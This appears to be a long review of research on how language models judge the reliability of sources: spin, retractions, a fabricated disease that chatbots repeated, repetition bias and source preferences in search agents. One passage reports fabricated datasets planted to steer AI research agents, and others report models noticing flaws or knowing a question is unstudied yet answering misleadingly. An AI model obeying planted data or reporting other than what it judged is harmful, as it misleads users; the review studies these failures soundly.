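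Current models do better on at least one of the four, judging certainty. Belem and colleagues showed 129 people 240 original and rewritten findings and sentences from radiology reports, and asked which version in each pair was more certain. GPT-5.4 mini's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The model beat Wührl's detector by 0.16 using only a prompt, the approach that had failed in 2024.

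Disagreement among people also limits what a test like this can show. Wührl's annotators agreed only modestly about causality and generality (a kappa of about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A model's low score may therefore partly reflect unreliable labels, since a model that disagrees with one annotator may well agree with another.

### Promotional language and spin

Some exaggeration is already in the researchers' own writing. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, built a dataset for detecting promotional language in biomedical research. Their texts are summaries of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Applicants have a reason to promote their work, so the rates of promotional language may not hold for papers.

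Annotators judged 550 sentences containing one of 11 adjectives about novelty. They considered whether the adjective praised the research, whether it was an extreme word such as "revolutionary", and whether it could be removed without changing the meaning. "First", for example, is promotional in some claims to priority but not in "first weeks of therapy". After discussion, the annotators agreed on 537 sentences and classed 73% of the adjectives as hype. "Groundbreaking", "revolutionary", "unparalleled" and "unprecedented" counted as hype every time and made up half of the positive examples, so a simple word list would catch that half. Words such as "novel", which was hype about a third of the time, are harder to classify.

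A hype detector doesn't need a second text for comparison, so running it on every page a model retrieves takes little compute. But hype and exaggeration are different problems. "Our groundbreaking study found that afternoon coffee drinkers slept 20 minutes less" is boastful but accurate. Shortening that finding to "coffee cuts sleep" removes the boast but makes the claim wrong, because it turns an association into a cause. A model could use hype as a reason to read more carefully, but not as evidence that a result is false.

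Spin in trial abstracts is closer to the real danger because it changes what readers conclude about a treatment. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models 30 abstracts that presented cancer trial results favourably even though the trials had failed to show a significant benefit. They also gave the models versions that researchers had rewritten without the spin. When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97%.

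The models recognised spin but were still swayed by it. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the treatment 3.4 points more beneficial on average after reading the original abstract, which had spin, than after reading a version rewritten without it. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes report an overall result where the original highlights a favourable subgroup. But clinicians and researchers who read the same abstracts in an earlier experiment rated the treatment only 0.7 points higher with spin. The models also repeated the spin in their plain-language summaries, at least according to three of the same 22 models, which rated all the summaries.

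When Yun and colleagues asked the models to decide whether the abstract had spin before rating the treatment, the gap fell from 3.4 points to 1.1. The same prompt helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts, where GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. All of these models are now old.

### Whether a model can correct a retelling

The best evidence on current models is Zyskind's *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026). He had models answer researchers who asked whether anyone had already studied their question. The models often described a paper as nearly answering the question when it differed in several important ways. He then asked them to check the papers separately, with the full text where available. In the main test, three models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

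Suppose a model checked news stories equally well, catching 87% of errors and wrongly rejecting 6% of accurate claims. If 39 of 100 stories inflated a causal claim, the rate for British health news in 2011, the model would catch about 34 of them and wrongly flag about 4 of the other 61. The 87% and 6% rates come from a different task, and judging whether a study supports a causal claim may be harder than judging whether it covers a given question. Still, a current model that has both the study and the news story can probably correct most plain mismatches, such as a missing age group or a correlation reported as a cause.

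A model may not say clearly that a question is unstudied, even when it can tell, unless the system makes it. In Zyskind's tests, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of a set of new questions to be unstudied when asked yes or no, but made that clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged better but had a wider gap between judgement and answer. Telling models to state their judgement first helped only a little, because they went on to overstate the earlier work. A fixed template closed the gap by building the answer from the model's judgement and its separate checks of the papers, which raised Astra's share of clear answers to 95%.

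This supports having models open the full text of original papers, but not treating a citation to a paper as proof that a claim is accurate. The system also has to check the model's own draft against the paper, as it would check someone else's summary, and rewrite whatever doesn't match.

Preferring reviews doesn't avoid this problem. A careful review may rate the evidence for an effect as weak, and a model can drop that rating as easily as it drops a paper's caveat. The results on spin still favour reviews in one respect, because reviewers who take the numbers from the full text don't depend on the abstract's concluding sentence, where a model reading a single trial is most likely to go wrong.

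The models that Yun and colleagues tested recognised spin but were still swayed by it. So although critics of fixed rankings can point out that models are now fairly good at judging a claim by its content, a developer can't assume that a model left to do so will act on what it notices. The model also needs something to check a retelling against. For what a study found, that is the paper's methods and results, even when the retelling comes from a more trusted publisher or from the paper's own abstract.

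## Whether the signs of a reliable source can be trusted

When a model can't check a retelling against the original study, it has to judge the page by reliability signals, which are features that help it guess whether a source is accurate. It needs some of these signals even when it can read the study, because it can't tell from a methods section that the researchers invented their data.

A signal is informative only if accurate sources show it more often than inaccurate ones. By Bayes' rule,

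odds of accuracy given the signal = odds beforehand × P(signal | accurate) / P(signal | inaccurate)

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being right, and that 90% of right claims and 60% of wrong ones appear in peer-reviewed papers. Appearing in one then multiplies the odds that the claim is right by 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%. If people learn to get wrong claims through review as often as right ones, the multiplier falls to 1 and peer review no longer helps a model tell them apart. Signals can also overlap. A respected publisher, a peer-reviewed journal and a professor's name often appear together, so a model that multiplied the odds once for each would count much of the same evidence three times.

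| Signal | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Document type | How close the writer was to the data, or how many studies they considered | Anyone can lay out a text as a trial report |
| Peer review | Specialists read the paper before publication | Reviewers seldom see raw data and may not check references |
| Publisher | An organisation has standards and a reputation to lose | One publisher can own both strong and weak journals |
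| Outlet rating | The outlet's reporting is usually accurate, or usually not | The rating covers the outlet, not the article, and many small sites have none |
| Named author | Someone is accountable and may have relevant training | Names and affiliations can be false or out of date |
| Date | The page could reflect recent findings | A new page can repeat an old error, and a stored copy can lack a later correction |
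| Citation count | Other researchers noticed the work | People cite papers they dispute or haven't read, and new papers have few citations |
| Retraction status | The journal found a serious problem | Journals never retract most flawed papers |

### An invented eye condition

In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania to test whether chatbots would filter out false medical information. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and darkened eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts, the first in March, and then two papers on a preprint server, dated 26 April and 6 May. Osmanovic Thunström deliberately forged signs of reliability. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she invented a university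 and a researcher because universities, and people who work at credible ones, rank highly as sources.

Anyone who read the papers could have spotted the hoax. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the papers credit funding to the Galactic Triad and thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

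In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot nonetheless described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of the chatbots' answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned screens.

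That November, bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes. In their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the problem and cite one of the fake preprints. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the condition more credible to language models. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe testing it.

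Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, then treated it as real a few days later. *Nature* also contacted *Cureus*, which retracted the article on 30 March because of "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". By the end of April the preprint server had removed both papers, about two years after they appeared.

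### Preferring papers and reading them

The case seems to count against preferring papers. A rule based on document type would have ranked the preprints above the blog posts, and the title of one preprint even describes it as an RCT (a randomised controlled trial). A rule based on peer review would have ranked the *Cureus* article highest, although that article is only a secondary source on bixonimania.

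But a model that traced the claim to its origin and read what it found would have caught the hoax. The reference in *Cureus* leads to a preprint full of jokes. The researchers who cited it evidently hadn't read it, and a chatbot that had processed the full text should have had plenty of reason to doubt it. Preferring reviews would also have worked, since no review described the condition, but it would hide a real condition that doctors had only just discovered.

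Reading the text was enough to expose the hoax only because the hoaxers confessed in it. A serious fraud would not include a confession, so independent corroboration is better protection. No other team had reported patients with bixonimania, and the blogs, the preprints and the *Cureus* reference all led back to the same people.

News coverage has made the hoax look slightly more obvious than it was. Smithsonian magazine gives one title as something like "Hyperpigmentation: A Real B.S. Design". In the reference list that Banchhor and colleagues published, the title is long and technical. It describes a study of blue light and eyelids and ends with "An RCT with an r-BS design", which a hurried reader could easily miss.

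Nobody has established whether the chatbots' answers came from training or from search. Osmanovic Thunström planned the project around Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use for training, but she also mentions that models take in live information. Search seems more likely for the earliest answers, because developers usually release a model months after its training data ends. A chatbot that described bixonimania in April 2024 had probably retrieved a page about it. Some of those answers may predate the first preprint, in which case the blog posts alone were enough to produce them.

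The difference affects what a developer can do about such errors. Removing a page keeps a search tool from finding it, and source weighting can reduce the page's influence while it is still online, but neither removes a claim that a model learned in training.

### What a retraction reveals

A retraction notice is among the clearest warnings a model can get, but it helps only if the model sees it. A copy of the *Cureus* article saved before March 2026 doesn't show the retraction, so a search index that relies on old copies will present the article as an ordinary peer-reviewed paper.

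A model's memory is a poor substitute for checking whether an article has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Depending on the model, they answered that 82–88% of the articles had not been retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. They rarely claimed that an unretracted article had been retracted. Across 34,070 such articles, they did so only 28 times when given titles and abstracts, and 55 times when given the full texts.

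In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and others asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. Newer models may do better, but their training can't include retractions issued after it ended, so a system should look up each paper's status when citing it.

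The absence of a retraction is very weak evidence that a paper is sound. Cureus reports that it had published 108,394 articles by the end of April 2026 and retracted 227 of them, or 0.2%. Suppose 20% of the papers in a journal with that retraction rate had a wrong main finding, and they included every retracted paper. Learning that a paper had not been retracted would lower the chance that its main finding was wrong from 20% to 19.8%.

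A retraction also doesn't prove that a finding is false. According to the news site Retraction Watch, 77 of 125 papers that *Cureus* retracted after Springer Nature bought it in December 2022 had problems with authorship, such as fake or unverified authors. The measurements of the 250 patients with dark circles may be sound. A model should stop using a retracted paper as support, but it shouldn't conclude that the opposite of the paper's claim is true.

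Signs of machine writing don't help much in finding bad papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) looked for 12 words typical of language models in the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024. These words appeared in 15.8% of retracted papers and 8.1% of the others, but retractions are so rare that only about one in 1,000 papers with such a word had been retracted. A filter based on these words would mostly remove sound work, including papers by researchers who used a model to translate their text.

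### Publishers, outlets and authors

*Cureus* also shows the limits of judging a paper by its publisher. Springer Nature publishes both *Cureus* and *Nature*, one of the most prestigious journals in science, but Web of Science, a major citation index, put *Cureus* on hold over concerns about the quality of its articles. A model that judged by publisher alone would treat the two journals alike. It would do better to consider the journal's own record, and better still to examine the paper.

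For news, a model can use purchased outlet ratings or rely on its own impression of each outlet. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) compared ratings from nine models with those of human experts. The average rank correlation was 0.50, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings. The models agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.79, probably because they learned from similar text. A developer who asks several models to rate an outlet therefore gets ratings that are not fully independent. Larger models more often declined to rate outlets they knew little about, which is the right response, while smaller ones made more errors. The models' ratings also showed political bias, and experts' ratings are themselves politically disputed.

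*The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., 2025) compared six models with experts and ordinary people. Even when the models agreed with the experts, they seemed to rely more on word associations than on the checks an expert would make. This shortcut could work well for famous outlets but fail on a new site that imitates their style.

An author's name is useful mainly if someone can confirm it. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that a journal retracted six medical case reports after their author admitted that one was fake but stood by the other five. The editor explained in an email, which Retraction Watch also published, that the authors generally lacked public records confirming where they worked and that some affiliations were out of date. A model could look for such records before or after publication, but the journal evidently investigated only after publishing the reports. It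 would also be a mistake to distrust every page without a named author, because health agencies often publish good advice under the agency's name alone.

People misread these signs too. *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, a Gavi article by Cambridge researchers, describes an event where four speakers presented their work and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest researchers got the most votes, ahead of an actor posing as a climate researcher and a scientist who had falsified her results. One of the honest researchers lost credibility because "galactic archaeology", a real branch of astronomy, sounded made up. One event with four speakers is weak evidence, but the audience made the same kind of error as a model that judges sources by presentation.

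### False advice in hospital notes

In a study for *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to false medical claims in different kinds of text. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes three sets of text. For the first, two physicians inserted one piece of invented advice into each of a number of real hospital discharge notes. For the second, physicians chose 140 examples of misinformation from more than 760 forum posts. The third consisted of short clinical scenarios written for the test. The researchers asked 20 models to identify anything incorrect or fabricated, and ran more than 3.4 million prompts.

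Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with neutral prompts, the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those in forum posts. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said in *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from his institution, Mount Sinai, that for these models the truth of a claim matters less than "how it is written".

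The gap between 46% and 9% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two sets contained different claims. The forum myths included a recommendation to use garlic rectally, which a model may have seen debunked many times, whereas nobody had debunked the false claims physicians had invented. One false line in an otherwise normal hospital note is also harder to notice than a post devoted to a myth. Physicians also wrote the clinical scenarios, and models accepted few of the false claims in them, so professional language can't fully explain the gap.

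The prompts give a cleaner comparison, because the researchers kept each claim the same and changed only how they introduced it. Overall, models accepted more false claims when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. When the prompt added that many people supported the claims, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points. An unsupported claim of authority can therefore sway a model, although it made no material difference for the forum posts.

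Larger models generally accepted fewer of the false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. Extra training on medical text didn't reliably help. These results suggest that current models would accept fewer of the claims, but the study doesn't include them.

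The press release is a small example of why a model should check official sources before repeating them. It gives the number of models as nine, while both Dennstädt and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) give 20. A system that always trusted an institution's account of its own research would repeat the wrong figure.

### Machine-written pages

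Language models have made it easy to produce pages that look professional. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how many machine-written pages AI search products cite. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of these pages, and a program that detects machine writing classed about 16% of those as machine-written.

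| Product | Share of cited pages classed as machine-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The detector made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 machine-written texts from a standard test, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same share of machine-written pages among the cited pages it assessed, and wrongly flagged none, about 23% of the assessed pages would be machine-written. The share among all cited pages could be lower, because the pages it couldn't assess included PDFs, the usual format for papers and official reports.

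Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the machine-written pages were accurate. A researcher might use a model to write a clear and correct summary of their own paper, and people can write bad summaries without any help. For source weighting, whether anyone checked the page against the study matters more than whether a model wrote it.

A site's prominence was a fairly good guide to whether a person or a machine wrote a page. The 25 most cited sites received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the machine-written pages. The other machine-written pages were spread over more than 1,700 sites. Of the sites the products cited, 59% appeared only once, and many of these are probably too obscure for a rating company to have assessed, so outlet ratings are most likely to be missing where a model needs them most.

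Even an official site can host machine-written text. The OECD keeps a public record of AI incidents that includes bixonimania. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, is labelled "AI generated" and carries a warning not to report the contents as the OECD's official views. The summary includes the fake papers but omits the blog posts, which may have been the chatbots' first source. A model that judged the page by its web address might trust it as much as the OECD's economic statistics.

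People who want to deceive a model can fake many of these signals at once, and they can fake primary sources too. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), researchers planted fabricated datasets where AI research agents could find them and steered the agents' conclusions in 31% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent. Forging a dataset's label is easy compared with forging a second set of measurements from a laboratory that the forger doesn't control.

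## What sways a model when its sources conflict

Forged signs of reliability can do harm only if models respond to them. To find out what models respond to, researchers give a model conflicting sources, change one feature at a time, and record which source it follows.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected web pages on both sides of contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and calculated each passage's win rate, the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

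Next they edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Opening the passage with a line saying it was about the user's question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence. A digest headlined "Does coffee make you sleep less?" has this advantage over a paper with a technical title.

Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4, an early Claude and three open models, all long out of date, and didn't show them web addresses or publication dates. But *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) also found that relevance matters, in 252,000 trials on six models. Each trial used two sources that differed in one feature and recorded which one the answer cited first. Relevance and position in the list had the largest effects. A recent date helped consistently, while signs of trustworthiness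 added little. The source cited first isn't necessarily the one the answer agrees with.

### Measuring the effect of a source's name

Schuster and colleagues isolated the effect of the source by inventing everything else. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings, products and so on, so nothing in a model's training could favour either version. They also invented the sources: government agencies, newspapers, ordinary people and social media users. Each of 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) saw two tables that disagreed on one fact and had to choose answer A or B. The preference score is

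SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where P is the probability the model gives to answer A. Suppose two tables give different birth dates for the same person, and the model gives the first date a 50% chance when neither table has a source. If that rises to 62% when the first table comes from a civil registry and the second from a social media user, the score is 12 points in the registry's favour. Schuster and colleagues averaged the scores over all pairs, with the tables in both orders, because models also tend to favour an answer for its position.

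The models ranked the sources similarly. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then individuals. Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and users with more followers. An academic title had only a weak effect. None of the sources was a journal or a university press office, so the ranking doesn't show where a paper or a press release would rank.

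Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of a model and a comparison, the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's behaviour and was stronger. In 38, the model clearly stated one preference and clearly acted on the opposite one. For example, two models relied more on younger people but rated older people as more credible. A developer therefore can't learn how a model weighs sources just by asking it.

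### Repetition can outweigh the source

The same team then tested whether repeating a claim could overturn the ranking. They set a government agency, which the models usually ranked highest, against social media users, which they usually ranked near the bottom, and presented the users' version in three ways.

| How the model saw the social media version | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two copies, both from the same user | 30 points |
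| Two copies, each from a different user | 34 points |
| One copy, with two users named above it | 6 points |

When the social media version appeared twice, every model switched to it, even if both copies came from the same user. Attributing the second copy to a different user moved the score only about 4 points further. When a single copy appeared under two users' names, the models stayed with the government's version. The models were swayed mainly by repetition bias, a tendency to favour a claim because it appears more than once in the input, and the number of users behind the claim had little effect.

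This bias matters when many sites copy one press release. A search about the invented coffee study might return the paper and five news stories based on the release. The caveat about cause would appear once and "coffee cuts sleep" five times. A model with this bias could follow the stories even if it normally favored papers over other sources. It might also undervalue reviews, giving one that combines 30 trials less weight than three copies of a press release because the review is a single document.

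The experiment used identical copies, whereas reporters reword what they take from a press release. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for paraphrases. But paraphrases are the copies most likely to remain after duplicates are removed.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning a small model worked better. Their results also suggest that a developer could group pages that share an origin and show the model one version with all the publishers' names above it. If the program grouped independent pages by mistake, it would hide real corroboration.

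### Real outlets and journals

Khan and colleagues used real publishers, which have reputations that invented newspapers lack. They gave 12 mostly small models pairs of texts with the same meaning, each labelled with a different publisher, and asked which text was better. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with each other.

Some of these preferences were sensible. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. A single ranking of journals for all subjects would miss this difference. Other preferences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the organisation's handle on X. Models also reacted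 differently to a source's age in years and to its founding date, even though the two contain the same information.

Since the paired texts had the same meaning, choosing by publisher wasn't necessarily a mistake. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trust the right publishers, using 132 real news sites with known reliability ratings. The researchers asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then told the model that one of the sites had given another figure, from a third of the true value to three times it, and recorded how far the model changed its answer.

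A well-calibrated model would change its answer more in response to a figure from a reliable site than to one from an unreliable site. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at telling the two apart. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

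Yang and Menczer found that models' ratings of outlets agree moderately with experts', so a lack of information about reliability probably isn't the whole explanation. Models also fail to use the information they have. Asking a model to rate the site before revising its answer helped. The test may also be somewhat harsh, because a newspaper's general reputation is weak evidence about Angolan schools in 1984.

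### When the speaker has to fit the subject

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models rated the credibility of vague New-Age statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study, people had found the same statements more credible from the scientist, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Guan had each model answer both as itself and as one of those people. The spiritual leader scored higher in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the other two were practically ties.

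When Guan replaced the New-Age vocabulary with physics terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", the scientist scored higher in 10 of the 12. Both versions were meaningless, so neither speaker deserved belief. The models apparently judged whether the vocabulary suited the speaker. A forger could exploit this by writing a false medical claim in a doctor's style and adding a doctor's name. But Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other wording might give different results.

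In another, more encouraging experiment by Guan, the models read a 20-week log in which one villager had forecast the river level correctly 18 times and another 10 times. All six models then trusted the better forecaster more on new river forecasts, by 16 to 41 points out of 100. Five of them extended this trust to the forecaster's natural explanations of other local events, but hardly at all to explanations involving spirits. Models that make little use of what they know about a news site's reliability can therefore still use a track record in the prompt.

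### Whether models check the numbers

Critics of fixed rankings want a model to judge the evidence in each text. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models do this when sources disagree. Their six models read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest. Pradhan and Goley varied how that source presented its estimate and measured its influence as

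influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the others)

A value of 0 means that the model followed the majority, and 1 that it followed the dissenter.

In one case, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. For a sample of 2,400 customers, the analyst's interval should be about 4 percentage points wide, so a width of 0.06 points is impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the interval looked suspicious but still estimated 52–55%, which gives the analyst an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

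When the dissenter described a plausible method, adding impossible statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Yet the models often found such flaws when they reviewed a claim alone. All six caught the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, though they also criticised every valid claim. Jargon from the wrong field had little effect on the dissenter's influence. The models could therefore reject an obviously unsuitable method, but they seldom discounted a plausible one because its numbers were impossible.

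Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. The table shows the dissenter's influence for the two larger Claude models and GPT-5.4.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

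They describe the result as blanket scepticism, because the checklist reduced trust in valid statistics too. That seems too pessimistic for these three models. Opus's gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics grew from 0.01 to 0.22, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. But two open models became more trusting of both kinds. A developer would also need to know the errors in advance to write such a checklist.

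Describing a method had a strong effect, whereas in the 2024 result scientific references barely helped a passage. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but newer models may be more swayed by text that looks like research. A model that appears to judge a study on its merits could be responding to the presence of a methods section.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues left out publishers in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). They gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a drug increases a gene's activity in certain cancer cells. The models then saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Given a supported and an unsupported hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol would rank the supported one higher about 74% of the time and Claude Opus 5 about 75%.

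Their probabilities were much less useful. By a standard measure of accuracy, neither model did significantly better than answering 50% every time. Igoe and colleagues also found that the models changed their probabilities too much after new results and were affected by the order of the results. The models gave too little weight to experiments with different drugs that work in the same way, which a biologist would consider relevant. Even current models, then, can often tell whether evidence makes a claim more or less likely, but are poor at judging by how much. This supports letting them rely on a careful review, in which the studies have already been weighed.

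### Agents searching the live web

In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, ran their own searches to handle 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. They could select as many results as they liked. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the result's source. This let Song and colleagues compare results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the page.

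Every model preferred some sites to others, and these preferences often outweighed quality. The team looked at pairs of results where the model selected only one and the worse result met one fewer requirement than the better one. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the model selected the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and types of request). When the sites were reversed, it selected the worse one 2% of the time. When both sites were neutral, it did so 19% of the time.

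Song and colleagues tested the effect of a site's name alone by swapping the web addresses of two search results and leaving the text unchanged. In searches for papers, models selected the same result 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it had a preferred site's address. In searches for products, the difference was 19 to 65 points.

The searches for papers also give the closest available evidence on whether models prefer papers to digests. A score of +10 in the table means that a model would select a site's results 10 percentage points more often than an average site's.

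| Site | What it mainly carries | Lowest and highest scores among 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | Papers on language technology | +16 to +47 |
| arXiv | Papers, mostly before peer review | +16 to +34 |
| Emergent Mind | Machine-written summaries of papers | −22 to +13 |
| Medium | Blog posts | −26 to −5 |
| Reddit | Forum posts | −38 to −21 |

All 12 models favoured arXiv and scored Medium below average, but they differed on Emergent Mind. GPT-5.6 Luna avoided it, while Llama 4 Maverick preferred it to an average site. Emergent Mind's machine-written summaries can look much like a page of papers, which may explain the split.

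This evidence that models prefer papers is weaker than it seems. The users had asked for papers, but Song and colleagues assumed every result would be one, so they left "is a paper" off the list of requirements. A blog post could therefore meet every listed requirement without being what the user wanted. A model that chose arXiv over Medium may just have been following the request, and might choose differently for someone who only wanted to know whether coffee affects sleep.

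Song and colleagues also showed how such preferences can arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and labelled the better product with an invented shop's name in 80% of the examples. After training, the models chose that shop 70–75% of the time when the products were equally good. Training on balanced examples weakened an existing preference for Amazon, reducing how often it was chosen over three rivals from 54–63% to 50–52%.

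Supplying missing information also helped. When a user set a price limit and the results didn't show prices, models tended to assume that a favoured shop was cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both results reduced the favoured shop's share by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the models that a web address has no connection with price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap worked better, but it only replaced one assumption with another. For a scientific question, the equivalent of adding the price would be opening the study, so that the model needn't guess the quality of the study's methods from the publisher's name.

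### How far these results apply to current search agents

Source preferences carry over from the simpler tests. Khan and colleagues found them stronger in larger models, and Song and colleagues found them stronger in newer members of two model families. But Song's agents saw only titles, snippets and web addresses, so their choices resemble those of an agent deciding which pages to open, or answering without opening any. The preferences might weaken once an agent reads the full text.

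Forced choices are a limited problem here. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom used it, and 11 of the 13 kept the same overall ranking. However, some of the larger models used it often, in up to 59% of conflicts without named sources. A current assistant can also describe the disagreement and attribute each claim to its source, which none of the study's options allowed.

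Repetition bias had the largest effect in their experiments, but it is also the hardest result to extend to current products, because the tested models answered without reasoning first and the largest had 72 billion parameters. A newer model that reasons step by step might detect that five stories share one origin, or it might detect this and follow them anyway, as Sonnet did with the impossible interval. Until someone runs the test on current agents, a developer would be wise to assume that repetition still sways them.

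The effect of position in the search results has been better tested, and it differs between models. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded real searches by GPT-5.4 and found that it cited 85% of the documents that first appeared in top position and 43% of those that first appeared fifth. They then changed only the order of paired documents that supported the same fact. Moving a document above the other raised its chance of being cited by 8 percentage points in the main test and had no effect in a second one. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from search engines placing better pages first. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's cited it in 57–59% wherever it appeared.

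Chance also affects single comparisons. When Selvam and Ghosh generated answers again from identical input, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a document changed. One answer that cites a digest instead of a paper is therefore very weak evidence of which the chatbot tends to cite.

No published experiment appears to have given a model both a paper and its own press release to see which it follows. Existing tests can't easily predict the result, because they mostly use claims that plainly contradict each other, such as two birth dates for the same person. The coffee paper and its press release agree on the 20 minutes but differ on whether coffee is the cause. A model might not treat this difference as a conflict, and could cite both in one confident sentence.

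In a direct test, researchers would give a model both texts and ask whether coffee shortens sleep. They would then swap the labels, so that the cautious text appeared to come from the press office and the causal one from the journal. If the model kept the caveat both times, it would be following the evidence, but if it dropped the caveat after the swap, it would be relying on the journal's name. Adding news stories based on the release, one at a time, would show how many it takes for the model to drop the caveat.

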